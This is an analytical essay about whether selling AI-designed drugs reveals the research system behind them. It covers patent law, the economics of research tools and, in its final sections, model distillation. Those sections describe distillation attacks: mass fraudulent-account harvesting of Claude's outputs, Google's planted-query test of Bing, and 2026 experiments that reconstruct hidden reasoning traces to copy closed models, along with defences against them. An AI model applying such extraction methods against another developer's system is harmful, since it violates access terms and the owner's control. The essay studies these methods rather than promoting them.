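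In *Celanese International Corporation v. ITC* (2024), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most American patent cases, considered whether the rule still holds. Celanese used a secret process in Europe to make an artificial sweetener called Ace-K, which it sold in the United States before September 2015. Its patents on the process had an effective filing date of September 2016. When Celanese accused a competitor, Jinhe, of importing Ace-K made by the patented process, Jinhe replied that Celanese's sales had made the patents invalid.

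Celanese accepted that the older cases were against it, but argued that the America Invents Act of 2011 had changed the rule. The Act denies a patent if the "claimed invention" was already on sale "or otherwise available to the public". Celanese had claimed the process, which nobody had bought or been able to learn from the sweetener. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument and found the patent claims invalid. It followed the reasoning in *Helsinn*, a 2019 Supreme Court case about a company that had agreed to supply a drug and asked its partner to keep the dose confidential. The justices held that a sale can trigger the bar without revealing the details of the invention. The Supreme Court declined to hear Celanese's case in April 2025 (Lovett, 2025, *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition regarding on-sale bar for secret processes*).

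The court reasoned that an inventor should not be able to exploit an invention commercially and then extend that exploitation with a patent, regardless of how much a buyer could learn from the goods. Brooks Kushman's *On-Sale Bar Remains Unchanged Under AIA* (2025), a law firm note, describes a sharp contrast with practice in other countries. In Europe, for example, a sale counts against a later patent only for what it made available to the public, so selling a sweetener that revealed nothing about how it was made would generally not prevent its maker from patenting the process later.

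American courts do consider whether a product reveals the invention when someone other than the patent applicant sold it. *W.L. Gore & Associates, Inc. v. Garlock, Inc.* (Federal Circuit, 1983) concerned a method of stretching PTFE (Teflon). Robert Gore discovered in October 1969 that the material did not break if he stretched it very fast, and his company applied for a patent the following May. Garlock, a competitor, argued that the patent was invalid because another company, Budd, had already been selling PTFE tape that it stretched on a machine bought in 1968 from its inventor, John Cropper of New Zealand.

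Budd had promised Cropper to keep the machine's details secret and had made its employees sign confidentiality agreements. Some du Pont employees had seen the machine, but the court did not think that this revealed the process. A visitor could not have learned from watching the machine whether it was stretching the tape, how fast, or at what temperature, and there was no evidence that the public could have learned the process by examining the tape. The court held that Budd's sales might have barred Budd and Cropper from getting a patent of their own, but did not bar Gore from getting one. The law favours a later inventor who promptly files an application that will make a process public over an earlier one who hides it.

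In 2020, the same court again considered sales by third parties, in a dispute between two chemical companies. According to *BASF Corporation v. SNF Holding Company*, a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, under the law before the 2011 reform, another company's sale of goods made by a secret process may not block an inventor's patent on that process unless the goods embody its essential features. Courts might therefore treat a biologic drug that carries revealing traces of its manufacturing process differently from a roll of tape, but they would have to decide how much the traces must reveal.

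A company that sells goods made by a secret process can therefore lose the right to patent the process, while someone else may still be able to patent it. If that rival sues, federal law gives the company a defence, provided it used the process commercially in the United States, in good faith and at least a year before the rival applied for the patent. The defence covers internal use as well as sales of what the process produced. Today a company in Budd's position could usually keep running its machine, but it could not stop the patent holder from licensing the method to other competitors, and the patent would make the method public.

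It is unclear how far this applies to Tarnwell. The courts developed these rules for manufacturing, and a research system doesn't make a drug the way a factory does. In 2003 the Federal Circuit decided, under a provision on imports, that a drug was not "made by" a patented method that researchers had used to identify it. A court might follow that reasoning and find that Tarnwell's drug sales did not put its research method on sale, or it might decide that Tarnwell had been profiting from the method all along. A cautious lawyer would tell Tarnwell to decide within a year of selling its first AI-designed drug whether to file for a patent. It would have to describe the method in the application, but without a patent it may have only secrecy to rely on, for as long as the method stays secret.

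## What one sold artifact reveals about the research system that made it

A rival could try to learn three things from Tarnwell's heart drug: what the molecule is, how the factory makes it, and how the AI system found it. Laboratory analysis identifies the molecule and may give clues to the manufacturing method, as it can with biologic drugs. The discovery method is the hardest to learn, because the AI system finished its work years before the factory pressed the first tablet and had no contact with the ingredients.

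The three also differ in value. A competitor that knows the molecule can sell the same drug once the patents expire, and one that also knows the manufacturing method can make it as cheaply as Tarnwell does. Only the discovery method would help a competitor find the next drug.

### Inventing a method of inventing

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why farmers in some parts of the United States adopted hybrid seed years before others. He fitted an S-shaped growth curve to adoption in each area and compared when it began, how fast it spread and where it levelled off. Part of the answer was that no single hybrid suited the whole country. Breeders had known the hybrid breeding technique since about 1918, but they had to develop good varieties separately for each region. Griliches called the technique "the invention of a method of inventing".

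The technique, double-cross hybridization, starts with inbreeding. A breeder fertilises corn plants with their own pollen for several generations, until each line breeds true. The inbred plants are small and weak, but crossing two unrelated lines gives vigorous hybrids, and crossing two of these hybrids gives enough seed to sell at a reasonable price. The farmer gets a large harvest, but seed saved from it does worse the following year because its genes have been reshuffled. Most farmers therefore buy new seed every year, and the seed company keeps the inbred parent lines.

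A company that sells hybrid seed is in much the same position as Tarnwell. Anyone can read how double-crossing works, so the company's advantage lies in its parent lines and its records of which crosses failed. But some plants in the production field pollinate themselves, so a bag of seed usually contains a few inbred seeds. A competitor can plant the bag, identify the inbred plants by their stunted growth and recover a parent line, though seed companies forbid this in their terms of sale. A tablet contains nothing comparable, because no part of the AI system goes into it.

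Economists disagree about how good the corn method was. *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*, a critical essay in Monthly Review, argues that research money moved to hybrids and breeders in effect abandoned the alternatives, so the hybrids' success does not show what other methods could have achieved.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, apply Griliches's phrase to machine learning and compare it to optical lenses, which were useful in spectacles but changed science far more through microscopes and telescopes. Many methods of inventing are useful in only one field. The OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse with genes that make it prone to cancer, changed medical research but is no use in aircraft design. Cockburn and colleagues think deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's AI models, is unusual because it can change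 how people do research in many fields.

They also explain why an owner might prefer to keep such a tool. The inventor of a research tool has trouble charging for everything that others later discover with it, because nobody knows in advance what those discoveries will be worth and contracts that cover them are hard to write. Tarnwell avoids the problem by making the discoveries itself.

Cockburn and colleagues expected some companies to gain a lasting lead by controlling data more than by keeping algorithms secret, since the basic algorithms were public and the data often were not. They also saw many new companies still entering the field. Leading developers now keep many of their algorithms secret too, but the point about data holds for Tarnwell, whose records of failed molecules would be hard for a newcomer to obtain without repeating the experiments.

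### What the buyer of a drug learns

Tarnwell cannot hide its molecule. The prescribing information for an American drug gives its chemical structure, what is known about how it works, and the main trial results. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, so competitors' chemists usually read about a molecule years before they can buy it.

They can use this information to make a similar drug. The patent often describes a series of related compounds, which helps them see what part of the molecule produces its effect. They keep that part, change the rest enough to avoid the patent's claims, and try to improve on the original. Drug companies call this fast following. Atorvastatin, sold as Lipitor, was the fifth statin on the American market, and it became the best-selling drug in the world.

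A fast follower saves money mainly because someone else has already taken the largest risk. Most drug candidates that enter human trials fail, often because acting on the chosen target (usually a protein) doesn't help patients. Once Tarnwell's trials succeed, everyone knows that its target is worth pursuing. But that knowledge applies only to that target. For example, knowing that statins prevent heart attacks doesn't tell a chemist which target to pursue for Alzheimer's disease.

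In real cases, much of the search stays out of view. Patent lawyers Jorge Goldstein and David Holman describe several in the law review IDEA (2026). In one, researchers used AI models to design new antibiotics without supplying any starting fragments. The models generated nearly 30 million candidate structures, which the team filtered down to 22 to synthesize and test. One of them, DN1, was strongly active against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections.

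If the researchers had sold DN1 as a drug instead of publishing their work, buyers could have worked out its structure but would not have seen the other candidates, the filtering rules or the results for the other 21 compounds. Those results would show a rival where not to look and could help train a better model.

Rivals learned more from Insilico Medicine's lung drug rentosertib. Insilico used AI to pick a new target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it, and it published both the target and the molecule. It also outlined its search for the molecule. The researchers chose regions of the protein, and the software proposed structures optimised for binding strength, novelty and other properties chemists look for. A competitor can now work on TNIK, but it still needs its own system to find a different target.

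A finished drug is also poor evidence of how good the search behind it was. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, applied Griliches's approach to the improved crop varieties of the Green Revolution. In a simple search model, each candidate is a random draw from a range of qualities, and the researcher keeps the best one. The sold product shows how good the best draw was, but not how many draws it took or how good a typical draw was.

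Suppose that quality follows an exponential distribution, in which most candidates are poor and a few are very good. The expected quality of the best of n candidates is then the average quality multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That sum is about 2.9 for 10 candidates and about 7.5 for 1,000. A laboratory whose average candidate is two and a half times as good can expect to do about as well with 10 attempts as a weaker laboratory does with 1,000. A rival could not tell from the winning molecule alone which laboratory made it. Tarnwell's headcount, trial registrations and computer purchases would be better clues, and the rival can find those without buying the drug.

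### How many bits a molecule carries

Information theory limits how much a molecule can reveal. Identifying one item among N possibilities takes log₂ N yes-or-no answers, or bits. Chemists often estimate that there are about 10⁶⁰ possible small, drug-like molecules, so identifying one takes log₂(10⁶⁰) ≈ 200 bits, or 25 bytes. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in eight bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, about 40 billion times as much.

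On average, a molecule can't reveal more about the system that designed it than the information needed to name the molecule. If S is the system and M is the molecule, the information that M gives about S is

I(S; M) = H(M) − H(M | S) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂(10⁶⁰) ≈ 199 bits.

H(M) is the uncertainty about the molecule before anyone sees it, and H(M | S) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the system completely. The choice of disease and luck in the laboratory also affect which molecule reaches the market, so H(M | S) is above zero and the true figure is below 199.

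The result does not depend much on the rough estimate of 10⁶⁰. If there were 10¹⁰⁰ drug-like molecules, specifying one would take 332 bits. A protein drug can carry more, up to about 4.3 bits per amino acid, or about 2,200 bits for a protein of 500 amino acids. Trial reports contain far more information, but they mostly describe how patients responded to the drug.

The ceiling shows that nobody can reconstruct Tarnwell's model from a tablet, but the number of bits doesn't measure their value. Goldstein and Holman describe an AI system that ranked approved drugs as treatments for diseases. Its top candidate for a rare immune disorder, idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease, was adalimumab, which doctors already used for arthritis. A patient whom other treatments had failed took it and went into long-term remission. The United States has roughly 24,000 approved prescription drug products,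 so naming one takes less than 15 bits.

| What the information specifies | Bits |
|---|---|
| One of 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules | about 199 |
| DN1, among the 30 million candidates in its search | about 25 |
| Adalimumab, among 24,000 approved drug products | about 15 |
| Whether acting on a new target helps patients | at most 1 |
| The contents of a trillion eight-bit weights | 8 trillion |

Whether a target works is a single bit of information, and a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials to learn it. A competitor learns it for free when the results come out. But it is a fact about biology, and it would have been the same if Tarnwell's chemists had found the drug without AI.

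The comparison with the weights is misleading for a different reason. The weights occupy eight trillion bits, but the skill they hold may need much less. Engineers often shrink models considerably with little loss. Reordering the units inside a neural network, along with their connections, also gives a different list of numbers that does exactly the same thing. A rival could even train its own system without recovering Tarnwell's weights, perhaps using a large collection of Tarnwell's outputs. A calculation about copying the system therefore can't be used to estimate how long the rival would take to build an equivalent.

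### What a patent makes the owner publish

Tarnwell will normally patent its drug, which requires publishing how to make and use it. The U.S. Code's *§ 112. Specification* also requires the description to include the best way the inventor knows of carrying out the invention, but the description need not explain how the inventor found it.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) does not ask for much detail on manufacturing either. Its *Training Materials for Examining Patent Applications* tells examiners that applicants should preferably leave out what is already well known, and that an examiner is unlikely ever to have enough evidence to doubt that an inventor has disclosed the best method. Since 2011, courts cannot invalidate a patent because the inventor held back the best method. USPTO's *How to Make the Claimed Invention* (2012) accepts one workable method if it is reasonably related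 to everything the applicant claims. Tarnwell could describe the route its chemists used in the laboratory and later develop a cheaper one for the factory without publishing it.

A dispute over a laboratory enzyme shows how little the route to a discovery matters. In the early 1980s, Michael Kotewicz and Gary Gerard of Life Technologies began trying to improve reverse transcriptase, which researchers use to copy RNA into DNA. The natural enzyme also destroys the RNA as it works, and for several years they couldn't find which part was responsible. In 1986 another group compared the sequences of related enzymes by computer and published a result pointing to one end of the molecule. Kotewicz and Gerard doubted it, but they experimented on that end to rule it out, and the experiments worked.

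When Life Technologies sued a competitor for patent infringement, the trial court held the patents unenforceable, partly because the inventors had sent the patent office an article without mentioning that it had led them to the invention. The Federal Circuit reversed in *Life Tech v. Clontech Lab* (2000), reasoning that an inventor's path to an invention is "expressly made irrelevant to patentability by statute". Tarnwell could therefore patent a molecule without describing the AI system that proposed it.

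Tarnwell might have to publish more to get a broader patent. A patent must teach skilled readers to make and use everything it claims without undue experimentation. The USPTO's examiners study a case in which the biotechnology company Amgen claimed all the genes for a class of proteins resembling the hormone EPO. The court rejected the claim because Amgen had explained how to make only a few of them. Tarnwell would face the same objection if it claimed every molecule that blocks a certain protein. Describing its search method might help answer that objection, but a narrower claim would let Tarnwell keep the method secret.

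### Who invented an AI-designed drug

A patent also needs a human inventor, as the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The court did not decide how much of the work a human must do. In February 2024 the USPTO advised that an AI-assisted invention qualified if at least one person had contributed significantly to it, even if the AI system had contributed enough that a human in its place would have been a joint inventor.

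The USPTO withdrew that advice on 28 November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and applies the ordinary test for inventorship. A person must have conceived the invention, which means having a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete solution, not just a goal or a research plan. The office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The guidance does not require applicants to publish their prompts or describe the AI system.

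Patent applicants must also tell the patent office, on a form called an IDS, about information that bears on whether they deserve a patent, but not about everything their AI system produced. According to *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (Akopyan, 2026), using AI does not create this duty, but what the applicant learns from using it can. If Tarnwell's system turned up an old paper describing a similar molecule, the company would probably have to disclose the paper, but not how the system found it.

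The patent may still fail later. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) finds the new guidance simpler than the old, but arguably less clear about an invention whose core idea came from AI. Goldstein and Holman argue that the team behind DN1 may not be inventors under existing case law if they only defined the problem, since they did not know DN1's structure until the AI system generated it.

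The guidance doesn't bind the courts, and judges had not taken a position on it by mid-November 2026, according to a law firm's alert reported in 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) connects the problem to *Fortress Iron*, an April 2026 decision about cable railings. The Federal Circuit held the patents invalid because the owner had left out a co-inventor and could no longer find him to correct the record. With AI, the records might not show which person, if anyone, conceived the invention.

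Goldstein and Holman predict that this uncertainty will push companies towards secrecy, and they want Congress to let owners file without naming individual inventors. Their prediction is plausible for a catalyst or manufacturing method that a company uses in its own plant, but less so for a drug, because Tarnwell has to publish the molecule to sell it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that inventions with no human conceiver may end up in the public domain. In the United States, drug regulation would still protect a new active ingredient from generic competitors for several years, but a company might not think that enough to justify expensive trials. In *AI-Generated Inventions*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman are unsure whether patents are needed to encourage people to generate inventions with AI, but see a stronger case for patents as a way to get those inventions developed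 and sold.

Lawyers therefore advise companies to keep evidence of what their staff contributed. Eckert Seamans' *Intellectual Property Update* (2025) recommends logs of prompts, changes and human selections. IPWatchdog considers records of the options inventors rejected, and why, the most useful, because a scientist who can explain why one candidate works and the others do not has probably understood the invention. These records are private, but they describe much of Tarnwell's search. If Tarnwell sued a competitor for infringement and the competitor disputed who had invented the drug, Tarnwell would probably have to hand some of them over. Courts usually restrict such material to lawyers and outside experts, so the risk is smaller than with publication, and it would not arise if Tarnwell never enforced the patent.

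### When the artifact is a research tool

A heart drug is an easy case because a competitor can use it for little research beyond the heart. By contrast, other laboratories want the reverse transcriptase in the Life Technologies case because it makes their own experiments work better. A buyer gains some research ability from using the enzyme, even without learning anything about how Kotewicz and Gerard found it.

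One company's product is often part of another's process. Scherer (1984), in *Using Linked Patent and R&D Data to Measure Interindustry Technology Flows*, traced this through the American economy. For 15,112 patents issued to large corporations in 1976 and 1977, his team recorded the industry each invention came from and the industries that would probably use it. About 26% covered processes for the company's own use and 7% covered goods solely for consumers. The other two-thirds were machinery, other capital goods and materials, which mostly went to other producers.

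The two-thirds figure includes forklifts and industrial adhesives, so the share of inventions that help anyone do research is far smaller. But the figure suggests that an owner who refused to sell anything other companies could use in production would give up a large part of the market. Scherer also explains that unless the seller can charge each customer exactly what the new machine is worth to that customer, customers keep some of the gain, and competition between sellers increases their share.

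AI chips are the hardest case for Tarnwell. Suppose its system designed a chip that halved the cost of training AI models, and Tarnwell sold it. A competitor could take the chip apart and still have no idea how the system designed it. But by using the chips, it could train twice as much for the same money, which would help it build a similar system. The calculation in bits does not capture this, because the competitor gains from running the chip without extracting information from it.

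Selling an algorithm gives away more, because a buyer who can read it can use it indefinitely and pass it on. If Tarnwell sold a faster way of training neural networks as readable code, the buyer would have the whole improvement. Compiled software would hide more of it, though an engineer with enough time could probably recover the method. A published mathematical proof is like readable code in that it contains every step of the argument, though not the failed attempts.

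Sellers can limit what buyers do with a tool. DuPont, which controlled the OncoMouse patents, at first asked researchers for rights in discoveries they made using the mice, and many scientists objected. Tarnwell could also keep its newest chip for itself and sell the previous one, or rent out computing time without handing over hardware. Customers would still get cheaper training, but Tarnwell could cut them off.

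Companies that buy AI may also become better at research. Acharya, Shao and Xu find that firms that adopt AI increase their research spending and become more productive, though adopters may differ from other firms in ways that are hard to measure. A seller of AI chips or training methods would strengthen such customers, some of which could become its competitors.

Tarnwell could avoid the problem by selling only drugs. A company whose system designs both drugs and chips would have to estimate how much each product would help competitors' research, and it might be wrong. In 1976, few people would have expected video game chips to be useful for scientific research, but the graphics processors that later companies developed for games became the standard hardware for training neural networks.

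## Whether a rival can train its own system on the outputs

A single drug holds too little information to reconstruct the system that designed it, but a rival could try to train its own system on every drug Tarnwell has sold. AI companies already train models on each other's outputs, and in 2026 several research groups measured how much a model can learn this way when the other company hides its model's reasoning. Their results apply to Tarnwell's drugs only if the drugs supply what such training requires.

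### How distillation works

Once the rival has collected a teacher model's replies to its questions, it trains its own student model on the question-and-answer pairs. Given a question, the student assigns some probability to the reply that the teacher gave, and the training procedure adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. Over n pairs, the procedure tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

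L = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x₁) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ)]

Here x is a question, y is the teacher's reply, and p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give the same reply. A pair adds nothing to the total if this probability is 1 and a lot if it is close to 0. Finally, the rival tests the student on questions outside the list, where memorised replies don't help.

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described a form of distillation in 2015 in which a student model learns from the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible answer. A teacher that sorts photographs might rate one picture as 90% likely to be a dog, 9% a wolf and almost certainly not a lorry. Those probabilities give the student more information than the word "dog", because they show that dogs look more like wolves than like lorries. Outsiders rarely get the probabilities and usually have to work from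 the reply alone.

A student needs many question-and-answer pairs, because each one changes it only slightly and a handful is easy to memorise. It needs the questions as well as the answers, since an answer such as "42" teaches it nothing without the question. The questions should cover the full range of the ability the rival wants, so a rival that wants a model that is good at mathematics in general would not ask only about triangles. Choosing the questions well saves a lot of effort. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) begins its history of the subject with researchers who in 2016 copied simple models, such as decision trees, using a moderate number of queries. Later attackers picked the most informative questions from public collections, or trained a second network to invent them.

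*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) measures a copier's access with two numbers. The query budget is how many times the copier can call the teacher, and the data budget is how many different questions it has available to ask. Tarnwell's rival has a large data budget, since it could easily write a hundred thousand drug-design problems, but its query budget is zero.

Training on the reasoning behind an answer also helps. Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they reply. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares students trained on full traces with students trained on final answers alone. On GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems, three small students scored 30%, 58% and 75% after training on traces, and 4%, 5% and 6% after training on final answers. On harder competition problems the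 difference was smaller, and for the weakest student it almost vanished (8% against 7%), probably because that student could not follow the reasoning.

Most leading developers now hide their models' reasoning traces and show a short summary or nothing. According to *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), useful information still gets out through answers, corrections, records of tool use and feedback on a user's attempts. The researchers tested defences that alter a teacher model's replies to make them less useful for training. A student model that gave more weight to the replies that taught it most had roughly 50% higher accuracy than defenders had measured with a student that weighted every reply equally.

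### Who chooses the question

An owner can sell an AI system's results in several ways, which differ mainly in who picks the question and how many answers an outsider sees.

| What the owner sells | Who picks the question | What an outsider sees | Pairs a rival could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished artifacts | The owner | The artifact, plus what patents and regulators make public | A few dozen a year, with the questions partly guessed |
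| Commissioned designs | The buyer, within a contract | The buyer's own brief and the design delivered | About one per contract |
| Access for selected partners | Each partner | Replies to the partner's own questions | Thousands or more, if a partner breaks its terms |
| Public query access | Anyone with an account | Replies to any question the owner allows | Millions |

Tarnwell's drugs belong in the top row. Suppose a small company asks Tarnwell to design a molecule that blocks a certain protein without harming the liver. The company then has one complete pair, its request and the molecule. If Tarnwell also handed over the candidates it rejected and their test results, the company would have many more pairs.

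One commission reveals little, and building a training set from a thousand high-priced ones would be expensive. In one of the 2026 experiments, 10,000 replies from a commercial model cost $173.28, less than two cents each. At a million dollars per commission, 10,000 would cost $10 billion. But if Tarnwell automated the service, put it on a website and cut the price to ten dollars, it would be running a public query service, even if the contract called it something else. Selling outputs therefore gradually becomes selling access as buyers gain more freedom to choose questions and each answer gets cheaper.

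Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of access for selected partners. In early April 2026, Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own software for security flaws. Allan Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) reported in June that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws and that Anthropic was expanding the project. In October, Anthropic merged the project with another programme into three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

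Glasswing partners choose what to examine and see the replies, so they have query access. Anthropic has far fewer users to watch than it would with a public model, and it knows who they are. A partner that trained a competing model on the replies would risk losing its access and probably being sued. Many maintainers of the affected software never use the model and receive only a report that their program contains a flaw. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found that after seven months only 217 of the thousands of reported flaws had a fix. Maintainers also have the code that the model examined, so they have both its input and its output. Someone who gathered thousands of these reports with the matching code would have a usable set of training pairs without using the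 model.

Large-scale copying has happened through public query access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The questions concentrated on what Claude did better than other models, such as coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which is useful for training by trial and error. A rival that buys Tarnwell's drugs can do nothing similar, because it can't use a tablet to grade its own molecules.

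A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), makes broader accusations. It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their model development. The advisory and Anthropic's report support the view that copying through queries is common, but neither shows how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on these competitors and published its totals without the records behind them. Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

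Rivals can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks. The rival does not choose the questions, but it sees them next to the answers, and a large enough collection will cover most of what customers want. An owner who sells access therefore has to worry about what every customer does with the replies.

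### Bing's clicks and the AlphaFold 3 server

A dispute in 2011 involved this kind of second-hand data. Google suspected that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was learning from Google's results. Google's engineers made up about 100 nonsense queries, such as "hiybbprqag", and rigged Google to return an unrelated page for each. About 20 engineers then ran the searches at home in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, with the Bing toolbar and the Suggested Sites feature switched on, and clicked the planted results. Within a couple of weeks, Bing was returning the planted pages for seven to nine of the queries.

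Google called this copying. Microsoft replied that it used anonymous data from customers who had agreed to share it, and that these clicks were only one of more than 1,000 signals Bing used to rank pages. The test results are consistent with both accounts. Google had set up the queries so that only the engineers' clicks could connect them with the pages, but Bing picked up fewer than one in ten of these connections.

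Google did not sell access to its ranking system in any ordinary sense, but anyone could type in a query and see the answer, and users' browsers sent some of these queries and answers to Microsoft. The test shows that Bing could pick up particular answers this way. It gives little evidence of whether Bing got better at queries nobody had typed into Google, which is the kind of improvement a rival would need from Tarnwell.

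The AlphaFold 3 server is an example of an owner restricting what users can ask. AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. When DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in *Nature* in May 2024, they withheld the code and weights and offered a free website. Users could submit their own proteins for non-commercial work, at first up to ten jobs a day. They had to pick small molecules from a short list, so they could not test their own new drug candidates. The terms also prohibited using the predictions to train a similar system. Isomorphic, which designs drugs, kept the commercially valuable use in-house.

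Competitors had systems comparable to AlphaFold 3 within months. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024. On a standard test of how often a system places a small molecule close to its true position, Chai-1 succeeded 77% of the time and AlphaFold 3 76%. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, the same month DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's code and let academics apply for the weights.

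These teams did not need the server's answers. DeepMind's paper described the system's design in detail, and the main training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured in the laboratory. Some of the teams also trained on structures predicted by older models that were already open. DeepMind's lead in this field shrank quickly because of what it had published and what was already public, though the restrictions on the website may have worked as intended. Tarnwell could lose its lead the same way if it published a paper explaining how its system worked, even if the system answered no queries.

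### What students learn when the reasoning is hidden

The 2026 experiments are more useful for Tarnwell's case because they test what a student can learn from a teacher that shows its answers but not its reasoning. In most of them, researchers trained a separate model to write a plausible line of reasoning from the question to the teacher's answer, then trained the student on this reconstruction together with the answer. The reconstruction can teach the student something even if it does not match the teacher's actual reasoning.

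In the best documented of these, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as one of their teachers. They sent it 10,000 questions in maths, science, programming and logic, and trained two small open models on the replies. Their reconstruction model had learned to write reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, an open model whose traces anyone can read. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, took a similar approach in November, with reasoning from four open model families and a much smaller student. They could see only the final responses of their closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

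The table gives the percentage of test questions each student answered correctly when trained without summaries of the teacher's reasoning.

| Experiment | Test | Student before | Trained on replies only | Trained on replies and reconstructed reasoning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: GPT-5.4 mini to Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 examples | Competition maths | 71.2 | 68.4 | 71.8 | 91.4 |
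| Same | Science and maths exam | 28.3 | 27.6 | 41.6 | 85.1 |
| Same | Coding | 28.9 | 0.8 | 27.7 | 66.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues: GPT-5.4 mini to Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 examples | Competition maths | 42.1 | 13.0 | 47.2 | 91.4 |
| Same | Science and maths exam | 16.6 | 6.3 | 16.6 | 85.1 |
| Shen and colleagues: GPT-5.6-Luna to Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5,000 examples | School maths | 27.2 | 42.8 | 51.8 | not reported |
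| Same | Competition maths | 15.0 | 23.4 | 29.8 | not reported |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen student did worse after training on the replies alone than with no training. Adding reconstructed reasoning closed about a quarter of the gap to the teacher on the science exam and almost none on competition maths or coding. With OpenAI's short summaries to work from, the student did somewhat better, reaching 76.0% on competition maths and 43.7% on the science exam, where it was still more than 40 points behind the teacher.

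Some of that improvement may not have come from GPT-5.4 mini. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same student directly on R1's reasoning, without querying OpenAI's model, it scored 72.2%, 43.7% and 33.2% on the three tests, at least as good as the results in the table. R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so a rival that already had R1 gained nothing measurable from the closed model's answers.

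Another test replaced R1 with a much weaker open model. A student trained on that model's own reasoning scored 63.2% on competition maths and 19.7% on the science exam. When the student was trained instead on reasoning the weaker model reconstructed for GPT-5.4 mini's replies and summaries, the scores rose to 73.2% and 31.6%, so here the closed teacher clearly contributed something. But the student had scored 71.2% and 28.3% before any training, so even a rival with a weak model of its own, which had the most to learn from the teacher, gained only two or three points.

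The results from Shen and colleagues look better for the copier, since their student nearly doubled its scores, but it started from a very low level. On a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give about 25%, the untrained student scored 0.2%, which suggests that it usually failed to answer in the required form. Some of the improvement on every test probably came from learning how to lay out an answer, which is easier than learning to reason. Without the teacher's scores, it is also impossible to say how much of the gap the student closed.

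The researchers also compared students trained on reconstructed reasoning with students trained on the teacher's real reasoning, using open teachers whose traces they could see. The students trained on reconstructions did better in 10 of 12 comparisons on maths and science. Hiding the traces therefore protects less than one might expect. A teacher's final response also reveals something about how the teacher reasons. An AI judge compared two reconstructions for the same problem, one based on a model's own response and the other on a different model's response with the same final answer. It judged the first closer to the model's real reasoning 57% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would give 50%.

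The number of examples a student needs seems to depend on how strong it already is. With 1,250 examples, the student in the November paper went from 27% to 52% on school maths, and quadrupling the number added only six more points. The student in the experiment on GPT-5.4 mini started out much better and needed more examples. It scored 67.0% on competition maths after 5,000 queries, below its untrained score, then 77.6% after 10,000 and 80.8% after 15,000. A rival whose own system was already close to Tarnwell's would probably be more like that student and need many difficult examples to gain anything.

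In *TraceForge* (October 2026), Wang trained a student model on 5,000 examples from coding sessions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which a third party had published online. On one coding test, the student scored 64.6% after training on Fable's real reasoning and 68.3% after training on a reconstruction in the style of the student's own model family. Wang reads this as evidence that students learn better from a familiar style. But Wang ran each setting only once, and the score with real reasoning fell to 33.5% partway through training before recovering, so a gap of four points could easily be chance. Wang, who also offers the reconstructed traces as a service, reports no scores for the student before training or for Fable. The trial did show that a copier can train on other people's published conversations without querying the original model.

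Wang also tried the reconstruction method that Zhang and colleagues had used, and the resulting student solved 3.7% of one set of coding problems and 6.6% of another. In the November paper, a student trained with the same method scored 28.5% on school maths, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model. Results this far apart suggest that the benefit depends heavily on details of the set-up, although researchers may not tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own.

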